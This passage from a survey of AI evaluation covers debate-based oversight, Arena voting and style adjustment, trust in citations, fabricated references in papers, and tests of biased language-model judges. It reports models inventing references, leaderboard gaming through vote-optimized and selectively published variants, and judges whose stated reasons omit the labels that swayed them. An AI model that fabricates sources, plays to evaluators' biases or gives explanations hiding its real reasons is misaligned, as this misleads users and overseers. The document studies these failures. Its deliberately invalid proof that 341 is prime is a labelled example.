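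*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser and four models as judges. Debate again beat a single adviser. When only the advisers could see the source text, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering alone, but judges did best when they read the text themselves. On questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the advisers had no extra information, debate brought little or no improvement over answering alone, and it lowered accuracy when the judge was the same model as the advisers. An opponent is therefore most useful when the judge can't see the evidence, and may not help a judge who can't follow the reasoning.

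### Advisers that choose their own answer

Consultancy in which the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time is a harsh test, since most AI systems are right more often and aren't told to defend a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that critics have objected to using this setup as a benchmark, and lets its advisers choose which answer to defend.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at this case, by keeping only the arguments for the answer the model would have given. The adviser chose correctly on 88% of questions when it had read a text that the judge hadn't. The judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. A judge who always agreed with such an adviser would be right 88% of the time but have a false acceptance rate of 100%. With an opponent present, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but accepted somewhat fewer of the right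 ones. The questions the adviser got wrong were probably harder than average, which may explain part of the judges' trouble with them.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. People often already have firm views on such claims. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one AI adviser, whether they accepted or doubted the scientific consensus, but the benefit was larger for those who accepted it. When judges who accepted the consensus started with a wrong verdict and kept it, their confidence rose by 20.0% after a single adviser and by 9.9% after a debate.

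## User votes and published papers: formatting, citations and fabricated references

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and recruited people to judge the answers. Public comparison sites collect far more judgements, from people who ask their own questions. But these votes are preferences without reference labels, so they can't show how many wrong answers voters accept.

### How comparison sites collect votes

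Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, reveals the names of the two competing models only after the user has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before the site lists it.

Anonymity stops voters from favouring a well-known developer, but style can still influence them. Users are the best judges of what they wanted, but often poor judges of whether a reply is correct, since many don't know the answer when they ask. One person can also have a lot of influence. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, but the longest session had 118 votes.

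### Separating a model's strength from its style

To turn votes into a ranking, the sites use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength, θ, based on which models it beats. To adjust for style, they add a term for differences between the two answers:

logit P(A beats B) = θA − θB + γ·(xA − xB)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when p is 50%. x holds the features of an answer, such as its length and how many headings and citations it has, and γ holds one coefficient for each feature. A regression finds the θ and γ that best fit the votes. Without the last term, the formula gives the ordinary ranking.

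In an invented example, models A and B meet in 1,000 votes, and one answer is always longer than the other by one unit:

| | Votes | Won by A | Share | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 460 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 66 | 33.0% | −0.71 |

A won 526 of the 1,000 votes, so the ordinary ranking puts A first. With the style term, θA − θB + γ must equal 0.30 and θA − θB − γ must equal −0.71, so θA − θB is about −0.20 and γ is about 0.5. For answers of equal length, the formula predicts that A would win only 45% of votes, so the adjusted ranking puts B first. If A's answers had always been longer, the regression could not separate A's strength from the effect of length using these votes alone.

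The adjusted ranking may not be fairer, because γ measures only an association between length and votes. Suppose voters don't care about length, but A writes long answers when it has solved the problem and short ones when it has failed. The votes and γ could be the same as in the table, but the adjustment would take away credit that A had earned for correct answers.

LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced the adjustment in *Does style matter?* (2024) and similarly warned that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The group planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself. When Reber and colleagues used double rewriting on reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than in plain comparisons. This is a reason to suspect that γ is also too large for human voters.

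The adjusted θ still measures preference. It estimates how often people would choose a model's answers if the measured features were equal, so a model can still score higher for an assertive tone or a misleading choice of facts, which were not among those features.

### What the adjustment did to rankings

LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting (headings, lists and bold text). For each feature, it measured the difference between the two answers relative to their combined total. An answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, but an answer of 520 tokens counts as about the same length as one of 500.

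AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model compares answers, also adjusts for length, but on a different scale. It divides the difference in length between two answers by the standard deviation of such differences, then applies the tanh function. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and a difference of three becomes 0.995, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra length hardly changes the adjustment.

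In LMSYS's data, length mattered far more than formatting:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while an extra unit of any kind of formatting raises it by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because longer answers tend to have more lists. The length coefficient can likewise reflect part of an association with quality, which no column in the table measures.

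Some models moved a long way in the rankings, in which several models can share a place:

| Model | All requests, before and after | Hard requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two smaller models, had ranked high partly because of votes that correlated with longer or more heavily formatted answers.

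Arena later extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With the extended adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. Treating tone as a bias in those cases would penalise a model for doing as asked.

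### Developers who train for votes

A developer can also train a model to win votes, as Meta did with the experimental Llama 4 Maverick. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that the version without this optimisation did significantly worse. The experimental version also fell when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis, so part of its advantage seems to have come from style, although its answers may have been more useful in other ways too.

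*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a different way to rise in the rankings, in which developers privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best score. According to The Decoder, Meta tested 27 versions between January and March 2025. Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If ten equally good versions each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. Adjusting for style can't remove this gain, which comes from random error, but new votes can. Arena still lets developers test several versions before release, but it marks a score from these tests as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

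Style adjustment is now common. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it in another comparison site's method, and Arena has published its own code. But the list of features to adjust for isn't settled. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula, because style had different effects there and needed more study. In May 2026, after Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, it added two corrections to several leaderboards. Voters in those comparisons had favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model wrote the chat's earlier replies.

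### Votes on answers with citations

On a site for models that search the web, most answers include links to sources. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on 13 such models between March and May 2025. They used the same kind of regression and added features of the citations.

Voters favoured longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). For requests that only needed a fact looked up, the length coefficient was only 0.156. Using a single length coefficient for all requests would therefore adjust too much for some and too little for others.

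The researchers then tested whether it mattered if a citation supported its claim. In about 800 conversations, they had a language model split each answer into claims, compare each claim with the page it cited, and label the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two otherwise equal answers, one extra unit of either raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

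Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, which is consistent with the votes but not established by them. Answers with many citations may also cover more ground, and voters may have preferred them for that. For some of the citations labelled irrelevant, the source was on a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond what the source said. Voters could notice this only by opening the source and reading it closely, and the votes don't show whether anyone did. The researchers describe their analysis as purely correlational and do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

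The number of citations also did not decide which model won. Models that reason before answering filtered out irrelevant pages and so cited fewer sources than similar models that don't, but they generally won more often.

Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat arena with and without web search, and hid the citations in the version with search so that they couldn't influence the vote. The version with search won 143 votes and the version without it won 156, with 245 ties. Voters preferred the version with search when they wanted a fact, so searching had improved those answers and not only their appearance. In the search arena, the version without search won 90 votes against other models that could search and lost 126. Citations may not explain the difference between the two arenas, because the requests and the opponents were different too.

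### A controlled test of citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) assigned citations at random, which a voting site does not do. They had 303 people ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. For some participants, the citations were web pages found by searching for the text of the answer, and for others they were pages found for other people's questions.

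Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression controlling for age, education and other characteristics, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random citations lowered it by 0.27 compared with relevant ones.

Participants saw only bracketed numbers after the answer until they moved the mouse over one, which showed the source's address. Ding and colleagues counted this as checking the citation. Participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (just under 10%). Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least once, and those 83 checked citations on about two of their ten answers on average.

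This makes the lower trust in random citations hard to explain. Participants could not tell whether a source was relevant unless they moved the mouse over its number. If these checks caused the overall drop of 0.27 points, trust would have had to fall by nearly 3 points whenever someone checked a random citation. But when participants checked random citations, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Their trust in later answers didn't fall either. Much of the difference may therefore be chance. Each participant saw only one type of citation, and the regression treated all ten ratings from a person as independent. This makes the results look more certain than they are, including the main result that citations raise trust.

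The abstract also claims that citations increased trust even when random. Based on the regression, answers with random citations scored only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. That is roughly one standard error, even assuming the ratings were independent, so the data are compatible with no increase.

### How the two results fit together

The two studies appear to disagree on two points. Search Arena voters rewarded irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones, while participants in the experiment trusted random citations less. Voters also rewarded additional citations, but in the experiment five citations did no better than one.

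If readers seldom look at sources, the first disagreement is smaller than it seems. An unopened link looks the same whether or not it supports the claim, so irrelevant citations should earn about as much approval as supporting ones. Readers who do check can notice the worst cases. A random citation from the experiment might lead to a page on a different subject, and the address alone could reveal this. The irrelevant citations on Search Arena came from models that had searched for the question, so they were often on a related subject, and a reader who looked at the address could still be satisfied.

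The number of citations may have mattered on Search Arena because voters saw two answers side by side and could easily notice when one had two citations and the other eight. Participants in the experiment saw one answer at a time and had no standard for how many citations to expect. Answers on Search Arena were also much longer, averaging 168 words even for simple facts, so more citations could mean that more of the claims had a source. In a three-sentence answer, one citation may seem enough. Average trust in the experiment was also already 7.7 out of 10 without any citation, which left little room for it to rise.

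Ding and colleagues found that people who checked citations gave lower trust ratings, but the researchers did not assign anyone to check. Doubt may have led people to look at the sources, or the sources may have caused the doubt. The researchers favour the first explanation.

Neither study recorded whether people accepted wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did, and in their experiment sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

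### Fabricated references and peer review

Besides citing real but irrelevant sources, a language model can invent a reference, with plausible authors, a title and a year, for a work that does not exist. A fabricated reference is the clearest case of a citation as a surface feature, because it can make a claim look supported but cannot support it. A reader can easily expose it by looking up the work. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits in which models frequently fabricated references or attributed claims to the wrong source. Researchers increasingly use models to draft summaries of earlier work, so fabricated references can reach peer reviewers, who are usually experts in the field.

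Acceptance of a paper that contains a fabricated reference doesn't show that the reference persuaded the reviewers. They may have ignored the bibliography, judged the paper entirely on its experiments, or discovered the fabrication and thought it too minor to matter. The authors may also have added the reference after the review. To find out whether fabricated references make reviewers more favourable, a researcher would have to give them versions of the same manuscript with and without such references.

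A list of accepted papers with fabricated references is even weaker evidence of how often reviewers miss them. Suppose a conference accepts 25% of its submissions, and someone finds fabricated references in 50 accepted papers. If 200 submissions had contained them, reviewers accepted those at the usual rate, and the fabrications made no difference. If 1,000 submissions had contained them, reviewers accepted only 5%, perhaps because papers with careless references tend to be careless in other ways too. Without checking the rejected submissions, nobody can tell which case is true.

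Automatic searches can also mislabel real references as fabricated, because a database may not find them. Liu and colleagues looked up the references in 1,746 papers from the main tracks of three language-processing conferences in 2025. They matched 86.7% of the 132,913 citations to a record in the Dimensions database by digital identifier or title, which left about ten unmatched citations per paper. Treating every unmatched citation as fabricated would mean accusing most authors at the three conferences, although the usual cause may be a misprinted title or a gap in the database.

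The researchers also removed the sentences containing these citations and asked six language models to write replacements that cited real papers. They could match 39.5% of the citations from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lowest share, 70.5% from GPT-5.1, and 81.9% from DeepSeek-V3.2, the highest. Because the same procedure matched far more of the human citations, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the models, which may have invented references or garbled real ones. No author corrected the models' work, so these figures are not estimates for papers that people write with a model's help.

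The fabrication rate also depends on whether one counts citations or papers. The papers in this collection averaged 76 citations each. If just one citation in 1,000 were fabricated, independently of the others, about 7% of such papers would contain at least one fabrication. The share of papers affected can therefore seem alarming even when nearly every reference is real. If the fabrications were concentrated in a few papers, the same number would affect a much smaller share.

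## Tests of language-model judges and comparison with human evaluators

Developers often use a language model instead of human voters to compare answers quickly. A model is also easier to test than a person, because a researcher can show it the same two answers twice, altering one the second time, and it will have no memory of the first comparison.

### How a test works

In a typical test, a model judge chooses between a better and a worse answer. The researcher then adds a surface feature to the worse answer, usually by having another model rewrite it, and asks the judge to choose again. If the judge switches to the worse answer, the feature has probably misled it. The share of verdicts that change over many pairs measures how sensitive the judge is to that feature.

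In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated tests of language-model judges for 12 possible biases, using a framework called CALM. Some of these biases, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, do not depend on how an answer is written. To test the effect of authority, they had a model invent a book and cite it in one of the answers. In one illustration, an answer supports the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 by citing page 143 of a computing textbook by a non-existent R. Patel.

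Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge may change its verdict even when the pair stays the same. Ye and colleagues therefore also had each judge repeat the comparison without any alteration. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed:

| Judge | Factual questions, repeated | Factual questions, one answer lengthened | Preference data, repeated | Preference data, invented citation added |
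|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.0% | 8.5% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 2.3% | 7.5% | 21.3% |
| GLM-4 | 3.0% | 11.3% | 11.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.6% | 11.6% | 9.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts when an invented citation was added to one answer, but it changed nearly as many when it judged the same pairs again without any alteration, so the 15.4% figure is not good evidence that citations swayed it. The other five judges changed their verdicts 5 to 24 percentage points more often with the citation than without it. The test used only 150 pairs, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books or quotations.

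The table doesn't show whether citations are more persuasive than length, because the two tests used different pairs of answers. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in the factual pairs differed more clearly in quality, which made the judges harder to sway.

CALM's rates also include verdicts that moved away from the altered answer. Emotional language changed 20% to 35% of verdicts on the factual questions, but the judges generally preferred answers without it. For those questions, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a relatively good answer and a weaker one, and the other pairs came from preference datasets, so a pair did not always contain one right answer and one wrong one. CALM therefore measures how easily a judge's choice changes rather than how often the judge accepts a wrong answer.

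All six judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones do better on some features but not on others. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues told GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who had written a comment, and the models' ratings hardly changed. But most of the 14 judges that Cai and colleagues tested in 2026 accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with a plausible explanation.

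### Length and lists

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, they used double rewriting to produce 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models and three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose one answer from each pair. Three people also judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

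They report *skew*, the share of pairs in which an evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration*, the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's. Neither measure uses a reference label for correctness.

The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People also preferred lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the list pairs. The model judges disagreed with people far more often about length.

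Tests on answer pairs where the better answer is known also show an effect of length. In *BiasScope* (2026), Lai, Ou and colleagues used a model to lengthen the worse answer in each pair from an average of 183 tokens to 375. The error rate of a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, then fell to 24.6% when they cut the lengthened answers back to roughly their original length. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

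Lai and colleagues also rewrote the worse answers to exploit several other biases, which made them about a third longer. Llama's error rate rose to 46.4%, then fell to 27.9% when they cut these answers to the original length. They conclude that length is not the main cause of the errors, but shortening the answers removed most of the increase. Cutting an answer also removes whatever was at its end, so the test can't cleanly separate length from content. These two judges are small and old by current standards, and the results may not apply to stronger ones.

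### Jargon and vagueness

To test jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote plain sentences in technical language. In their example, the claim that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became the claim that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Their vague answers made many general claims instead of a few specific ones, so vagueness changes an answer's content and is only partly a surface feature.

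The reward models favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for each feature. Some of that disagreement may come from how the measure treats ties. People could call a pair a tie, but the measure as defined counts a tie as a vote against the altered version. If people saw no difference between two answers and a model picked the one with jargon, that counted as a disagreement.

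The reward models may have learned to favour these features from human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train all four. When only one of the two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with other qualities that people value, such as detail. In the rewritten pairs, which kept other qualities more similar, people were less drawn to jargon, but the reward models still favoured it.

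People only said which answer they preferred, so whether jargon makes them accept wrong answers is still untested. The results do suggest that a model trained with one of these reward models could learn to use more jargon than people want.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by adding training examples, a method called *counterfactual data augmentation*. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer people had rejected. They then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to this new version. They also added ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

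| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

On average, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed. The method worsened the results for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. In the added pairs, the answer with the feature was always the rejected one, so the pairs trained the reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. Adding an equal number of pairs in which the better answer has the feature might avoid this, but the researchers didn't test that.

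### Hedges

The EMBER benchmark, which Lee and colleagues introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), comes closer to measuring false acceptance. A judge sees a question, a reference answer and an AI system's answer, and decides whether the system's answer is correct. GPT-4o added hedges to one version of each answer and expressions of confidence to another, and human annotators checked the results. The table shows how often five judges accepted answers by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct and 156 wrong:

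| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedges made four of the five judges stricter towards correct and wrong answers alike. For GPT-4o, the criterion c rose from about −0.27 to +0.29, and d' fell from about 2.4 to 1.8, so it also became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Some of the hedges were strong enough to explain part of this, since a judge might reasonably treat "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but..." as a refusal to answer.

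Expressions of confidence, such as "I am confident that", had much weaker effects, and most of them also lowered acceptance. GPT-4o accepted 16.7% of the wrong answers with them and 17.9% without them. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in preference data, where people avoided hedges but didn't favour explicit certainty.

The judges also compared 823 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 93.3% of the time when neither answer had a hedge or an expression of confidence, 96.2% when only the wrong answer was hedged, and 88.3% when only the correct answer was hedged. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 77.0%, 94.1% and 46.8%.

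A judge's penalty for hedges can reverse its ranking of two models. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. A developer who relied on such a judge would have a reason to train models not to hedge.

### Citations with true and false claims

If a citation makes a model more likely to endorse a false claim, the model may give too much weight to citations, or the citation may confuse it. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing true claims too. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in equal numbers. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and each also appears without a citation.

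AuthorityBench measures how often a prompt containing a claim induces a factual error in a model's response. A second model, Qwen3-8B, identifies the errors. The results are relevant to model judges, which also have to read citations without being misled by them, but they can't be converted into false acceptance rates because the tested model isn't asked to judge an answer.

Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points in all seven models tested. On false claims, the error rate fell by about 7 to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, rose by up to 5 points in three other models, and hardly changed in DeepSeek V3.2.

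If most errors on true claims were denials, as Khurana and colleagues assume, then fabricated citations made Llama, Claude and GPT less likely to accept claims, whether true or false. Excessive trust in authority would have had the opposite effect. An experiment with only false claims would have made these three models look more accurate with citations, because it would not have measured their additional errors on true claims.

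The doubt may be partly due to poorly matched citations, since half of them came from a different field than the claim. On legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 made errors in 7.0% of cases with a legal citation and 35.7% of cases with a citation from another field. For general-knowledge claims, even the "real" citations named publications from other fields, because the source dataset had none for general knowledge. Fabricated citations also did the most harm to true claims in this category. The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference.

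Khurana and colleagues also state that true claims with fabricated citations produced the most errors in every model, but by their own figures this is false for two of the seven. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.1% of these prompts and on 42.2% of false claims without a citation, and adding a citation to false claims did not reduce its errors. For DeepSeek V3.2, the corresponding error rates were 16.3% and 19.4%.

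### Text that reads like medical writing

Clinical language combines jargon with a familiar professional format. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts based on hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, they found that safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language.

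This result concerns how models handle false information in general, not how they compare answers. Discharge notes and social media posts also differ in much more than vocabulary. Isolating the effect of clinical style would require an experiment that rewrites the same content in different styles.

### Searching for unknown biases

All these tests start with a feature someone already suspects. Lai and colleagues automate the search for others. They begin with seven known biases and have a "teacher" model rewrite the worse answer in each pair to exploit one of them. The judge under test chooses an answer and explains its choice. If it chooses wrongly, it must explain its reasoning further, and the teacher looks for a new bias in that explanation. The teacher then rewrites answers from JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objective correctness labels, to exploit the suspected bias. If the judge's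 error rate rises, the method adds the bias to the list and repeats the cycle.

Lai and colleagues searched seven small judges for biases and found between 14 and 48 in each, including preferences for unusual information and for answers that exactly match a source text. These counts are probably too high, because any increase in the error rate was enough to confirm a bias, and a rewrite with no real effect would pass nearly half the time by chance. The researchers also measured the biases' average effect, a 6.9-point rise in the error rate, on the same pairs they used to select the biases, which makes the effect look larger than it would be on new pairs.

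They then built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, by producing 6,200 altered pairs of answers and keeping only those that another model, Qwen3-32B, misjudged in both orders. After human checks, 1,178 pairs remained, and GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. Because the pairs were selected for being misjudged, this rate doesn't estimate how often GPT-4o errs on ordinary pairs, even with these biases added. The benchmark is more useful for comparing judges. Four of the five models tested did no better than chance, but Doubao-Seed-1.6 was wrong only 20.4% of the time.

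### What judges say about their reasons

A judge's explanation may omit what influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with a supposed source or date, then swapped the labels. For the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. An "expert" label in place of "unknown source" made a difference of 18 points.

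Neither judge mentioned the labels in any of its explanations. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead, so a developer who read the explanations to check for bias would have found no sign of it. The prompt told the judges to consider correctness and clarity and asked for only a brief reason, so longer explanations might have revealed more.

Ye and colleagues had found the opposite with invented citations, which judges gave as a reason for preferring an answer. Citations are part of the answer and normally count in its favor, so they sound like a better reason than a label dating the text to 2025. Judges' explanations may therefore mention the influential features that sound like good reasons and omit others.

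### People and models on the same items

To learn whether people or models are more susceptible to a feature, a researcher has to give both the same items. Nahar and colleagues gave the same news comments to 505 people and three models. Each person rated the logic of 32 comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because it is traditional. One group saw no label, and the others saw a label attributing the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance.

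Without a label, people rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average. That rose to 3.35 when the label named a human author and 3.37 when the label was "human with AI assistance". Their ratings of sound comments stayed at about 3.84 under every label. The human label therefore narrowed the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5, so people became worse at telling them apart.

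The models' ratings barely changed with the labels. The gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments was about 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' gaps were larger than those of people who saw a human label, but not larger than those of people who saw none. The comparison is rough because people and models may use the scale differently, but a model's ratings can clearly stay stable across labels without separating sound from fallacious comments especially well.

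*The Silent Judge* also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, and swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels on short stories shifted the model's choices by 22 points. The task may explain the difference, because a label can easily sway a choice between two good stories, while a fallacy is a definite error that the judge can find.

Hedges affected people's judgments less than models'. Nine people judged 100 of EMBER's items, three for each version of the answers, and were right 87.3% of the time with plain answers and 87.0% with hedged ones. Like the models, they had the reference answers, so they could ignore the hedges and compare each answer with the reference. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues showed that people without a reference answer do respond to hedges. With only 100 items, the test could also have missed a difference of a few points.

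Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues tested both human and language-model evaluators in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, misinformation and cues of authority can sway both.

The table sorts the features by these comparisons. "Model only" means that people showed no comparable effect on the same items.

| Feature | Classification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
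| Lists | Shared | Preferences (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Cues of authority | Shared | Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues |
| "Written by a human" label on a fallacious comment | Human only | Ratings of logic (Nahar and colleagues) |
| Hedges, with a reference answer at hand | Model only | Correctness verdicts (Lee and colleagues) |
| Length, jargon and vagueness | Model only | Preferences (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
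| Flattery | Model only, for model judges | Preferences (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Assertive tone throughout an answer | Untested | – |
| Clinical style | Untested | – |
| Label giving the date of an answer | Untested | – |

The model judges chose the more flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models chose it at a rate close to that of people.

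### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two evaluators can agree because they make the same mistakes. Yet researchers often validate a model judge by how often it agrees with people, and Bharadwaj and colleagues treat disagreement with people as the model's error. Suppose a person and a model judge each pick the correct answer in 70% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If both always pick the answer with a list, and that answer is correct in 70% of pairs, they agree on every pair. The judge would then get a perfect score when measured against the person, although both are still correct on only 70% of pairs.

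Reward models learn from human choices, so they are likely to share human mistakes. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people and reward models agreed most closely about lists. This agreement does not show whether the lists made the answers clearer or only made them look more organised.

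## Expert grading of mathematical proofs

Agreement between a model judge and ordinary voters is weak evidence of accuracy. Mathematical proofs allow a better test, because experts with enough time can usually establish whether a proof is correct. Presentation can still affect the grade. Although every step can be checked in principle, a competition proof can run to several pages, and a grader who can't follow all of it has to take some steps on trust.

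### Bluffed steps

A *bluffed step* is one that a proof presents as established although it isn't. The term describes the effect on the reader and implies nothing about the writer's intentions. The writer may call an unproved claim obvious, cite a theorem in a stronger form than the real one, or make an error inside a long calculation. This short proof contains one bluffed step:

> Claim: 341 is prime. Proof: 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, so 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. Therefore 2³⁴⁰, which is (2¹⁰)³⁴, also leaves a remainder of 1, and 2³⁴¹ leaves a remainder of 2. Hence 341 divides 2³⁴¹ − 2, and by Fermat's little theorem 341 is prime.

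The calculation is correct and Fermat's little theorem is real, but the theorem implies only that every prime n divides 2ⁿ − 2. Some composite numbers also have this property, including 341, which is 11 × 31.

A writer could also use the other kinds of bluff to support the claim that 341 is prime. If 341 were not prime, it would have a prime factor below 19. The writer could say it is obvious that none of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides 341, or could list the remainders on division by these primes as 1, 2, 1, 5, 1, 3 and 1, where only the fifth is wrong.

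A bluffed step can also lead to a true conclusion. Since 13 divides 2¹³ − 2 = 8,190, the same misuse of Fermat's theorem "proves" that 13 is prime. The proof is invalid even though 13 is prime, so experts have to grade the argument and not just the result.

### The first expert grades

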